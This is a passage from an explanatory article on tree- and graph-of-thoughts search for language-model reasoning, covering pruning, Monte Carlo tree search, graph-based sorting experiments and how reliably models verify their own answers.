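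Pruning helped on average, but it also removed correct answers. Yao and colleagues found that the evaluator sometimes labelled words "impossible" even when the puzzle was already solved. Crosswords use rare words, and GPT-4 treated one of them, "agend" (an obsolete form of "agendum"), as a misspelling of "agenda". One "impossible" label ends a branch, so a mistake like this can make the controller discard an entirely correct board. Without pruning, the search found the correct solutions to four puzzles, three of which the pruned search had failed to solve within 100 steps. It returned only one of the four solutions, because the rule for choosing a final board picked the wrong board for the other three.

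Any large dictionary would show that "agend" is not a typo, but the model's mistake about the word never appears in the final answer. A reader sees only a wrong or incomplete grid, so counting the false claims in a tree's answers would miss this kind of error. A wider search doesn't help much either, because the same model scores every branch and is likely to reject the same word each time. Yao and colleagues suggest letting the model look things up, so it could check the word instead of relying on memory.

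### Writing, word problems and factual questions

For a task with no right answer, the team gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of them. In the tree method, GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted five times to choose one, then wrote five passages from that plan and chose one the same way. GPT-4 also graded the passages for coherence out of 10. Direct answers averaged 6.19, a chain that planned before writing averaged 6.93, and the tree averaged 7.56. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the researchers preferred the tree's passage in 41 and the chain's in 21, and found the other 38 about equally coherent.

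The same model wrote, chose and graded the passages, so the human comparison is better evidence, although the judges were members of the team. A simpler method, having GPT-4 revise its direct answer up to five times, raised the average score from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's. Revising the tree's passages raised their average to 7.91.

The tree made little difference on more ordinary benchmarks. The team tested it on 100 questions from GSM8K and 100 from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. For each question, the model wrote five strategies and voted for one, then wrote five solutions and voted for one. Accuracy rose from 86% with a chain to 90% with the tree on GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. With so few questions, either gain could easily be chance.

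Yao and colleagues expected small gains because GPT-4 was already good at these tasks with a chain of thought, and its limit on StrategyQA was missing knowledge, which better reasoning doesn't supply. This limit matters more for hallucination than the puzzle scores do. Five strategies that rely on the same false memory will all fail, just as forty chains can all give Murakami as the answer.

### Monte Carlo tree search

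Breadth-first and depth-first search both depend on judging unfinished work. Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, judges a state by continuing from it to a complete answer and scoring that. It repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Selection: start at the question and move down the tree, choosing one child at each node, until reaching a state with room for new thoughts.
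2. Expansion: generate one or more new thoughts there.
3. Rollout: continue from a new thought to a final answer, and score the answer.
4. Backpropagation: add that score to the record of every state on the path back to the question.

A common rule for choosing a child in the selection step is to take the one with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

Q is the child's average score so far, n is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets how much the search favours rarely visited branches. Suppose c is 1.4 and a state has had ten visits, eight to child A, which averages 0.6, and two to child B, which averages 0.5. The formula gives about 1.35 for A and 2.00 for B, so the search tries B next, despite its lower average. B's second term shrinks with each visit, so if B keeps scoring badly, the search goes back to A.

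This addresses one weakness of breadth-first pruning, because a low early score postpones a branch instead of deleting it. But an average of one or two rollouts is unreliable, so the search starts almost at random and has to use tokens before its scores become useful.

### Cold starts and exhausted branches

In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) measured how much this slow start hurts the search. They tested two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, on GSM8K and the harder Math500. They limited each search to 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 or 10,000 generated tokens per problem, and recorded its accuracy, whether it produced any complete answer, and why it stopped.

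One of their two methods, DPTS, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. With 3,000 tokens per problem, it produced a complete answer to only 26% of the Math500 problems with the 8B model and about 29% with the 3B model, because it had spent its budget on partial branches. With 10,000 tokens, that share rose to about 70% for both models, and the 3B model's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5%. Running out of tokens was less of a problem on GSM8K, whose solutions take fewer steps. There the 8B model produced an answer to 67% of problems at the smallest budget and 99% at the largest.

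The other method, SSDP, saves tokens by merging similar branches. It turns each new thought into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with its siblings, and merges any two whose similarity is above 0.75. Each merge permanently discards the unexplored continuations of the thought that was merged away. At 3,000 tokens, SSDP had an answer for 67 to 69% of the Math500 problems, more than twice as many as DPTS. But it used only about 2,000 tokens per problem even when it had 10,000 available, because it ran out of branches to extend.

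The worst case was GSM8K with the 3B model, where 1,308 of the 1,319 searches at the smallest budget ended with no branches left. Accuracy stayed at about 24% as the budget grew. Mahila and colleagues think the smaller model represents different thoughts with similar numbers, so a threshold that works for the 8B model merges distinct steps. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test other thresholds.

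The 8B model did better with SSDP on GSM8K, scoring 56.6%. But Pushkin and colleagues got 81.4% on that benchmark by asking a Llama-3.1 model of the same size for a single chain. The set-ups differ, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. Mahila and colleagues compared the two searches with each other but not with a single chain, so we can't tell from their results whether either search was worth running.

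Their records of why each search stopped are useful for tuning a tree. If most runs hit the token limit before producing an answer, the tree needs a higher limit or fewer branches. If most runs end with tokens to spare and nothing left to extend, raising the limit won't help, and the tree needs less pruning or merging.

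## Building a graph of thoughts: split, solve, merge and refine

A tree of thoughts can drop a bad branch, but it can't combine the good parts of two branches. To make this possible, *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) proposed splitting a problem into parts, having the model attempt each part several times, and then having it merge the best partial answers. The graph records the model's own steps, unlike a knowledge graph, which stores facts about the world.

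### The four parts of the definition

Besta and colleagues define the method as a tuple:

(G, 𝒯, ℰ, ℛ)

G is the graph of thoughts V and dependencies E, as before. An edge means only that the controller told the model to use one thought when writing another, not that the model did so.

𝒯 is the set of transformations, the operations that change the graph. Each one can add thoughts V⁺ and edges E⁺, and can delete thoughts V⁻ and edges E⁻:

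V′ = (V ∪ V⁺) \ V⁻
E′ = (E ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻

Three transformations do most of the work:

- Generation writes k new thoughts from one existing thought v, so V⁺ = {v₁, …, vₖ} and E⁺ = {(v, v₁), …, (v, vₖ)}. Chains and trees grow this way too.
- Aggregation writes one new thought w from k existing ones, so V⁺ = {w} and E⁺ = {(v₁, w), …, (vₖ, w)}.
- Refinement rewrites a thought in place. It adds no thought, only a loop from v to itself, so V⁺ is empty and E⁺ = {(v, v)}.

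The evaluator ℰ scores thoughts. It can use the whole graph, because some scores only make sense relative to other thoughts, and it can call the language model if no program can do the scoring. The ranking function ℛ returns the h best thoughts, usually those with the highest scores.

The definition doesn't specify who chooses the next transformation. In this system the user does, by writing a "graph of operations" before the run starts. This plan lists every split, attempt, score and merge in order. The controller follows it and keeps a separate record of the thoughts and scores so far. The model generates the thoughts, and in one task it can also choose how many passages to split a text into. But it can't change the order of operations, and a new kind of problem needs a new plan.

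### Sorting 32 digits

The main example is sorting a list of digits from 0 to 9, with repeats. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model used in these tests, tended to get the number of repeats wrong when a list was long. The plan is based on merge sort, a standard algorithm that sorts short lists and then combines them.

Ordinary code does the scoring, by counting errors:

error = X + Y

X is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. Y compares how often each digit appears in the output and in the input, and adds up the differences:

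Y = Σ |count of i in output − count of i in input|, for i = 0 to 9

Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3, 0 and the model returns 0, 1, 3. Every neighbouring pair is in order, so X = 0. The output has one 3 where the input had two, so Y = 1, and the error is 1. If the model had returned 0, 1, 1, 3, the error would be 2, because the output would have one extra 1 and one missing 3. The score is a crude measure of disorder, since 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4 has only one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. But a score of zero means the list is correctly sorted, and the code can check this without knowing the answer.

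For 32 digits, the plan has four steps:

1. Split the list into two halves of 16.
2. Sort each half five times, score every attempt, and keep the best.
3. Merge the two sorted halves ten times, score every attempt, and keep the best.
4. Ask the model to repair the merged list ten times, score every attempt, and keep the best.

Besta and colleagues printed every reply from one run:

| Step | Attempts | Fully correct | Errors in the list kept |
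|---|---|---|---|
| Sort first half | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort second half | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Merge | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Repair | 10 | 1 | 0 |

In each half, the four wrong attempts were identical, so a majority vote would have returned the wrong list, while the error counter picked out the correct one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, at least one of five is right about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), but a majority is right only about 6% of the time.

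Merging can introduce mistakes that none of the earlier thoughts contained. Both halves in the merge prompt were correct, but all ten merged lists were wrong, mostly because the model dropped or added a digit.

Eight of the ten repair attempts added errors. The list they started from was missing only a single 1, but one attempt returned a list with ten errors. The successful attempt was another case of a right answer with wrong working, because the model falsely wrote that eleven digits were missing. The code scored only the list, so this claim did not affect the result.

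### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also make a theoretical case for graphs using two quantities. Latency is the number of steps along the path to the final thought. The volume of a thought is the number of earlier thoughts that have a path to it and so could have contributed to it.

A graph that starts from one thought, doubles three times to reach eight, and then merges in pairs back to one has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 22 thoughts. Its final thought has a latency of six, because it is six steps from the start, and a volume of 21, because all the other thoughts lead to it. The final thought in a chain of 22 also has a volume of 21, but its latency is 21. In a tree that doubles three times and never merges, each final thought has a latency of three and a volume of only three.

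For N thoughts and a branching factor of k, the general pattern is:

| Structure | Latency | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | N | N |
| k separate chains | N/k | N/k |
| Tree | logₖ N | order of logₖ N |
| Graph | logₖ N | N |

On these terms, the graph is the only structure with both low latency and high volume. The comparison assumes that every structure has the same number of thoughts, that every thought takes the same time to write, and that parallel branches run at the same time. It also assumes that the graph is a complete tree joined at its leaves to its mirror image. Real tasks fit these assumptions only loosely. When the model sorts 128 digits, the last merge takes longer than each initial sort because it writes eight times as many digits.

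Real volumes can also be much smaller than those in the table. The printed sorting run used 31 replies, but most were retries of the same step, and the 26 rejected attempts add nothing to volume because no path leads from them to the final list.

Volume counts the earlier thoughts that have a path to the final answer, whether they are true or false. If one of the 21 earlier thoughts is false, it can therefore affect that answer. Drawing on more thoughts gives the model more material to use, but it also creates more opportunities for an error to reach the answer.

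### Results with GPT-3.5

Besta and colleagues tested 100 lists at each length and compared the graph with two trees, one wide and shallow, the other narrower and deeper. On lists of 128 digits, the graph had a median error about 62% lower than the wide tree's and cost over 31% less. People usually quote these figures for the method.

The graph's advantage over the narrower tree grew with the length of the list. The graph was barely better at 32 digits, but its median error was about 61% lower at 64 digits and 69% lower at 128. This makes sense if the benefit comes from splitting long lists into pieces the model can handle, because a list of 32 is already close to that size.

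The graph's median error was also about 65% lower than a single chain's at 64 digits, but the graph cost far more to run. The researchers left voting over the answers of several chains out of their published results, so the paper doesn't show how well chains would do at the same cost.

Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, later reran the 128-digit task on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 50 test lists:

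| Method | Average errors | Cost per list | Average errors after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 18.4 | 15.9 cents | 18.2 |
| Graph | 12.7 | 5.0 cents | 12.1 |

Here the graph made about 31% fewer errors and cost about 69% less. The drop in errors is smaller than in the original study and the saving is larger, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because one study reports medians and the other averages. Tuning the number of attempts and repairs barely changed the gap, which suggests that the graph's advantage wasn't just due to well-chosen settings.

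It still made about 12 errors per list. Every common programming language has a sort function that makes none.

### What earned the gain

The error counter explains part of the success because it lets either method keep a correct attempt that most of the other attempts contradict. In SPCL's *Graph of Thoughts*, the official code from the researchers' laboratory, the error counter scores attempts in a separate step from the final check of the answer. The plan then uses these scores to choose which attempt to keep.

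However, the counter can't be why the graph beat the tree, because both used it. In the rerun by Fricke and colleagues, the tree's controller has the model sort the whole list 20 times, keeps the version with the fewest errors, and then has the model try to repair it over several rounds. The obvious difference is that the graph's controller first splits the list into eight lists of 16. It then has the model sort each one five times and merges neighbouring lists, with ten attempts per merge.

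It also accounts for much of the saving. A single round of the tree's search produces 20 × 128 = 2,560 digits, whereas the graph's 40 short sorts produce 640 in total. The merges produce another 3,840, which makes them the largest part of the graph's output. Merging may also be the harder step. The tuning software set two attempts per sort instead of five, but 13 per merge instead of ten, and every merge failed in the printed run. Besta and colleagues nevertheless concluded from their results that combining partial answers is usually easier than solving a large problem from scratch.

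A short program can merge two sorted lists perfectly. Neither team reports a version in which the model sorts the short lists and code merges them. Their results therefore show that splitting helps, but not that the model needs to do the merging. For sorting, using the model to merge may only add errors.

Splitting adds overhead because every part needs its own prompt, and each prompt repeats the instructions and examples. In the keyword-counting tests, this overhead became significant as the pieces got smaller. Using shorter examples reduced it.

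#### Scores that depend on the right answer

In keyword counting, the model counts how often a text names each country, and the score is the total difference between its counts and the correct ones. The model counts each paragraph ten times, and the plan keeps the attempt with the lowest score. The correct counts therefore guide the search as well as being used to grade the final result.

Set intersection, in which the model lists the numbers that two sets share, works the same way. Its score counts missing numbers, extra numbers and duplicates, which requires the true intersection. In the printed run, only two of five attempts on one half and one of five on the other were correct, and the plan kept a correct one each time. (Merging was easy here, since the model only had to put one list after the other, and all ten attempts succeeded.)

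Using these scores doesn't make the comparison with the tree unfair if the tree has access to them too, but it limits how far the results apply to ordinary use. The search as described needs a program that produces the right counts, and anyone who has such a program doesn't need the model's counts.

Merging documents is closer to work that people would give a language model. The task is to combine several overlapping non-disclosure agreements into one, and no simple program can do it. The model itself scores each draft from 0 to 10 for lack of repetition and for how much of the original information it keeps. The controller asks for each rating three times, averages them, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

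score = 2ab / (a + b)

A draft that scores 9 for avoiding repetition and 3 for keeping information gets 4.5 overall, so a draft can't make up for lost clauses by being concise. But neither rating measures whether the draft adds clauses that aren't in any of the originals, so a model could invent an obligation and still get full marks on both. The graph's high scores on this task are therefore not evidence that it reduces hallucination.

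### Keeping a store of checked steps

In the sorting plan, each operation passes its result to the next. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead builds a graph in which every accepted step stays available to later steps. A proposer suggests a step, a verifier accepts or rejects it, and a reporter decides when there is enough to answer the question. In the experiments, one model plays all three roles under different prompts, although a program can replace the verifier.

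They illustrate this with a small logic problem. All monkeys are mammals, every animal is either a monkey or a bird, all birds can fly, and anything that can fly has wings. Rock is an animal but not a mammal, and the question is whether Rock has wings. The proposer might first derive that Rock is not a monkey. Once the verifier accepts this, a later step can combine it with the second premise to conclude that Rock is a bird, and further steps can conclude that Rock can fly and so has wings. Each new step can use any combination of premises and accepted steps.

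To find out which parts mattered, they removed some and tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 534 logic questions from the FOLIO dataset. The possible answers were true, false and unknown.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 62.9% |
| One chain | 64.6% |
| Vote over 16 chains | 63.3% |
| Cumulative Reasoning | 73.0% |
| Without the verifier | 64.2% |
| Without random choice of premises | 68.7% |
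| Without either | 67.2% |

Without the verifier, accuracy falls to about the level of a single chain, so the checking seems to matter more than the shape of the graph. The last row complicates this, because also removing the random choice of premises unexpectedly raises the score by three points. That is only 16 questions, so it could be noise. With GPT-4 the advantage was smaller, at 87.5% against 85.0% for a vote over chains. The researchers also found 74 flawed questions in the set, some with contradictory premises or wrong answers in the key.

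The Cumulative Reasoning paper offers a proof that its method is at least as likely as a tree of thoughts to reach the right answer. The proof assumes that the verifier is nearly perfect and that each step is at least as likely to be right in Cumulative Reasoning as in a tree. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the second assumption, so the proof adds little to the experiments.

If the verifier accepts a false step, storing accepted steps can make things worse, because every later step can build on the false one. A more dependable verifier reduces this risk. On 500 competition-style maths problems, GPT-4 scored 54.2% when it did its own checking and 72.2% when the system could also run Python code. The two versions used different numbers of worked examples, so the code may not account for the whole difference. Python can be used to check the model's calculations, but not the facts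 it recalls.

### Writing the graph in a single reply

Besta's method and Cumulative Reasoning both spread the work over many model calls. *On the Diagram of Thought* (Zhang, Yuan and Yao, 2024) describes a model that writes the whole graph in one reply. To do this, the model needs further training on examples of reasoning in the right format.

The model marks each passage as a proposal, a criticism or a summary, and adds short records that number the steps and list what each one depends on. A step can only depend on steps with lower numbers, so the reasoning can't be circular. While the model writes, a validator program blocks records that break the rules, such as one that refers to a step that doesn't exist. No outside program decides which idea to explore next.

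In one worked example, the question is whether the point (4, 6) lies in the region where x > 2, y > 5 and x < 10. The model proposes a check of each condition and approves all three. It also proposes checking whether y > 0, which is true, but the critic rejects this check because that condition isn't part of the question. The three approved checks are then combined in the summary, which gives the answer yes.

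Zhang and colleagues use category theory, a branch of mathematics, to define a good summary. In the simplest case, it is all the approved statements joined by "and". They prove that if the approved statements can all be true at once, the summary can be true too. The proof doesn't show that the critic will approve only true statements, or even only compatible ones. The validator can call a solver to check statements written in a formal notation, but statements in ordinary prose have no such guarantee.

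Once the critic has marked a proposal as valid or invalid, nothing later in the reply can change that mark, which could make errors harder to fix. If the model approves a false statement and later detects the error, it can leave the statement out of the summary, but the approval stands. The paper supports the design with examples and proofs but gives no benchmark scores, so whether the design makes answers more reliable remains an open question.

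### Changing the graph while it runs

A fixed plan works poorly when nobody knows in advance how to divide a problem. Framework of Thoughts, which Fricke and colleagues released in February 2026, is software for running chains, trees and graphs whose plans can change along the way. Besides producing thoughts, an operation can add or remove later operations. For example, if the model breaks a question into three sub-questions, the controller would add three operations to answer them.

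The software keeps two graphs. The execution graph contains the completed and planned operations, and the reasoning graph contains the thoughts so far and what they depend on. Operations can run in parallel, so two of them might try to change the same part of the plan at once. To prevent this, an operation can rewrite only unfinished steps that depend on it and on no other branch.

The software also stores results for reuse. In the worked Game of 24 example, the tree reached the numbers 4 and 6 by four routes and treated each copy as new. With stored results, the controller does identical work only once. Reusing results within each game cut the average cost on the 100 test games from 29.6 to 25.1 cents, and also reusing them across games cut it to 16.1 cents. Reuse saved nothing on sorting, where the operations didn't repeat. Across six combinations of method and task, running operations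 in parallel and reusing results made the searches 1.9 to 35.4 times faster.

These are gains in speed and cost. The tests used three existing methods, and the plan for graph of thoughts stayed fixed. Fricke and colleagues leave it to others to build fully automatic methods on top of the software, so their results don't show whether a graph that adapts to the problem gives better answers than one that a person planned.

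## Scoring the steps: when the model judges its own work

Every tree or graph of thoughts needs an evaluator to decide which thoughts to keep. A bad score can remove the right branch or keep a false step that later steps build on. A plain chain doesn't carry this risk, so a more complex structure is worth using only if its evaluator is good enough.

### What can do the scoring

The simplest evaluator is the model itself, which rates one thought at a time, as in Yao's tree of thoughts. This needs no training, but the ratings are noisy, and rewording the prompt can change them.

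The model can also compare thoughts in pairs. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the controller pairs thoughts at random, has the model pick the better of each pair, and repeats this with the winners until only a few are left. Losing thoughts can re-enter later rounds. On 100 Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-3.5, a tree with ordinary ratings solved 34.3%. Replacing the ratings with comparisons raised this to 36.3%, keeping the ratings but letting discarded thoughts return raised it to 39.0%, and making both changes raised it to 41.0%. Comparison therefore added only about two points. It also always produces a winner, even when both thoughts are wrong, so it can't by itself show when the controller should backtrack.

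A step scorer, usually called a process reward model (PRM), is a separate model trained to score each step of a solution. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) used one to guide tree searches on 23 maths problems. The searches took more computation than finishing several chains and keeping the one with the best score, but did not do significantly better. With so few problems, the test could have detected only a large difference. The scores also became less reliable as the reasoning got deeper, and on problems unlike those in the scorer's training.

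An exact program, such as the error counter for sorted lists, is the best evaluator where one exists. But if a model writes the program, the program can be wrong too. In one batch of tests in *VerifierBench* (2026), between 68 and 75 of 222 model-written checkers rejected every solution, right or wrong, and these accounted for over 93% of all false rejections. Running each checker on one solution known to be right would have exposed them.

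### How an evaluator's errors add up

Each round of pruning is another chance to delete the right branch. If there is one right branch and it survives each pruning with probability 0.9, the chance that it survives three is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%.

If a tree has only one right branch and the evaluator has a 90% chance of keeping it at each pruning, the branch has about a 35% chance of surviving ten prunings. A tree with several right branches is more likely to keep at least one, unless the evaluator makes the same mistake about all of them.

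Accepting wrong candidates does the most damage when right ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are right and the evaluator accepts each right one with probability 0.9. On average, it accepts 9 of them. If it accepts each wrong one with probability 0.2, it also accepts 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so only 9 of the 27 accepted candidates, or 33%, are right. If that probability is 0.02, it accepts 1.8 wrong ones, and 83% of the accepted candidates are right.

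In general, let p be the share of candidates that are right, τ the chance of accepting a right one and f the chance of accepting a wrong one. Then

share of accepted candidates that are right = τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses these quantities to work out what extra attempts can achieve. With few attempts, an imperfect evaluator does nearly as well as a perfect one that accepts the same share of right candidates. With many attempts, success reaches a ceiling. For a controller that returns the first candidate the evaluator accepts, the example above gives:

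| Candidates allowed | A right one is among them | Right one returned, f = 0.2 | Right one returned, f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% | 57% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 33% | 83% |

When f is 0.2, going from 10 candidates to 50 adds almost nothing. Asking the evaluator to rate the same candidate several times helps less than it might seem to, because the ratings are not independent. A model that mistakes "agend" for a misspelling will probably do so each time.

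### What the first tests found

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate an evaluator must be before a tree is worth building. CodeLlama-13B, a small code model, wrote database queries, as well as short programs to solve GSM8K math problems. The researchers simulated evaluators of different quality with a program that had access to the correct answers. It returned the true score with probability τ (here a measure of overall accuracy) and the reversed score otherwise.

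They compared tree search with re-ranking, which finishes several candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking up to τ = 0.8, then overtook it at about 0.9. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

Most real evaluators fell short of that level. When shown one right and one wrong query, GPT-4-Turbo gave the right one the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 93.8% on the GSM8K programs, but the researchers considered it too expensive to use in the searches, so they never tested their best evaluator in a tree. On the harder set of queries, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 89.2% when it was shown whether each query ran and what it returned. Even so, tree search was not significantly better than re-ranking with any real evaluator.

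In self-correction, the model reviews a finished answer instead of a single step. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer, and then answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The first drop was only eight of 200 questions, but scores fell for every model they tested on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonsenseQA after one round.

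Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose to 89.7%. But CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test, so learning that an answer is wrong narrows the options.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's checking of its own answers with checking by an exact program. The tasks included graph colouring (giving each point in a network a colour so that no two linked points match), Blocksworld (a planning puzzle about restacking blocks) and "Mystery" Blocksworld (the same puzzle with misleading names). In the self-checking setup, GPT-4 revised its answer until it accepted one or ran out of rounds. In the other setup, GPT-4 made up to 15 independent attempts and the program picked out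 any that worked.

| Task | One answer | Self-checking loop | 15 attempts, exact checker | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

The first three columns of results come from 100 problems per task, so the small differences could be due to chance, but the sharp drop in graph colouring is not. GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid colouring, including those it had found on its first attempt, and then produced worse ones.

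Yao's tree solved 74% of the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4 as its evaluator. A likely reason for the difference is that the tree used the scores only to rank partial solutions and kept five at a time, so it could still succeed when some labels were wrong. The self-checking loop relied on a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer.

### Whether reasoning models check themselves better

Models trained to reason at length before answering solve far more problems than GPT-4 did in 2023, but tests from 2025 and 2026 don't show a matching improvement in how well they catch their own mistakes.

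Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, testing 37 open models on nine tasks. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the worked example with f at 0.2, the gain is 33 − 10 = 23 points. When the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 checked their own answers, the gain was close to zero. Reasoning training made Qwen3 much better at solving problems and better at judging answers from unrelated models, but it also made the model more likely to accept its own wrong answers.

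Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for two older model families. The model's first check may already have missed any error that remains in the final answer.

Other tests also found that some models are worse at catching their own errors than those of other models. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B flagged its own flawed logic 17.3% of the time and another model's 44.1% of the time. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested stronger models on difficult maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also caught them least often in Gemini's solutions rather than its own.

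Access to tools helps but doesn't solve the problem. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line and can run tests on what they build. The researchers replayed each session up to the first complete solution, scored that solution with the official test, and compared the result with the agent's own verdict. The agents detected 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of right ones. Because many first solutions were wrong, only 52% of those the agents passed were right, so a pass was weak evidence that the work was right. Checking was still worth doing, because the agents repaired about half of the errors they detected, and their later work raised accuracy by 25 points on average.

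Whether revision helps also depends on how often the first answer is right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the formula

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H,

where A is the initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started at 79.5% on GSM8K, with R at 48.1% and H at 4.2%, and gained 6.5 points. With the same two rates but a starting accuracy of 95%, it would have lost about 1.6 points.

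Zhang tested 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Some of the gains from revision may come from a poor first attempt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, still far below what Pushkin and colleagues got from a model of that size with a single chain.

The best evidence in favour of self-checking comes from an older model without built-in reasoning. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own Blocksworld plans one action at a time. The prompt contained the puzzle's rules and instructions to look up what each action requires, check that those conditions hold, and write out the resulting state. With up to ten rounds of revision and a vote over five checks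 in each round, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. With an exact checker in the same loop, it reached 91.5%.

The instructions accounted for most of the gain. On a harder version of the puzzle, self-checking with the full instructions but no vote raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Asking the model only to verify the plan by chain of thought gave 57.5%. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training also made small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions.

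### Whether checking is easier than producing

People often defend self-evaluation on the grounds that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains why this should be true. Producing an answer can require searching through many candidates, while checking involves only one. A checker can also produce answers by testing candidates until one passes, so the extra work in producing an answer is the search.

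This works well for arithmetic and code. Solving a Game of 24 puzzle can mean trying thousands of sequences of operations, but checking a solution takes three calculations. Software can check whether a program passes its tests, even if writing the program took hours.

Models can get even easy checks wrong. Checking a graph colouring only requires looking at each link in turn, yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still gave the wrong verdict. Bohnet's prompt worked better because it made the model carry out the check step by step.

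Checking a remembered fact does not let a model avoid a search, because recalling the fact involves none. To check whether Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model has to know who won, which it also needed to know to answer the question. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in their nine tasks, where checking brought larger gains in maths, Sudoku and logic than in tests of science and general knowledge.

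Facts that a model has half learned are a partial exception. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could usually recognise a fact before they could recall it. They saw the same pattern when they asked GPT-5.4 for basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Neither recall nor recognition worked well for old lottery numbers, which few web pages mention. Increasing the model's reasoning effort did not close the gap between recall and recognition.

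If those rates also held for the model's own answers, 87% of the scores it accepted would be right, up from 50%. But the wrong scores in that test were altered versions of the right ones, and a model's own mistakes are harder for it to reject. In one experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model accepted 2% of unrelated wrong answers, 11% of easy ones and 31% of hard ones.

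*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for this with questions about medical images. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. This held for all six models, after allowing for how lenient each one was and how convincing its errors were. If a model accepts its own false memories as readily as its true ones, τ and f are equal, so the check doesn't help.

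Updated facts cause a related problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers when checking. Such an evaluator would approve two branches that contradict each other. The evaluator needs information that the model lacked when it wrote the branches, such as a retrieved document.

### Measuring an evaluator before trusting it

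An evaluator can be tested on steps that a person or an exact program has already labelled right or wrong. Two rates matter:

false-accept rate = wrong steps accepted / all wrong steps

false-reject rate = right steps rejected / all right steps

A model can judge most answers correctly and still be useless as an evaluator. GPT-4 judged graph colourings correctly 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been correct 76.4% of the time.

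Labelled steps already exist for maths. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes PRMBench, which has about 80,000 of them, and ProcessBench, where the evaluator must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the evaluator's accuracies on flawed and sound chains, so an evaluator that approves everything scores zero. For other work, the test steps should come from the same model whose steps the evaluator will judge, because that model's natural mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones.

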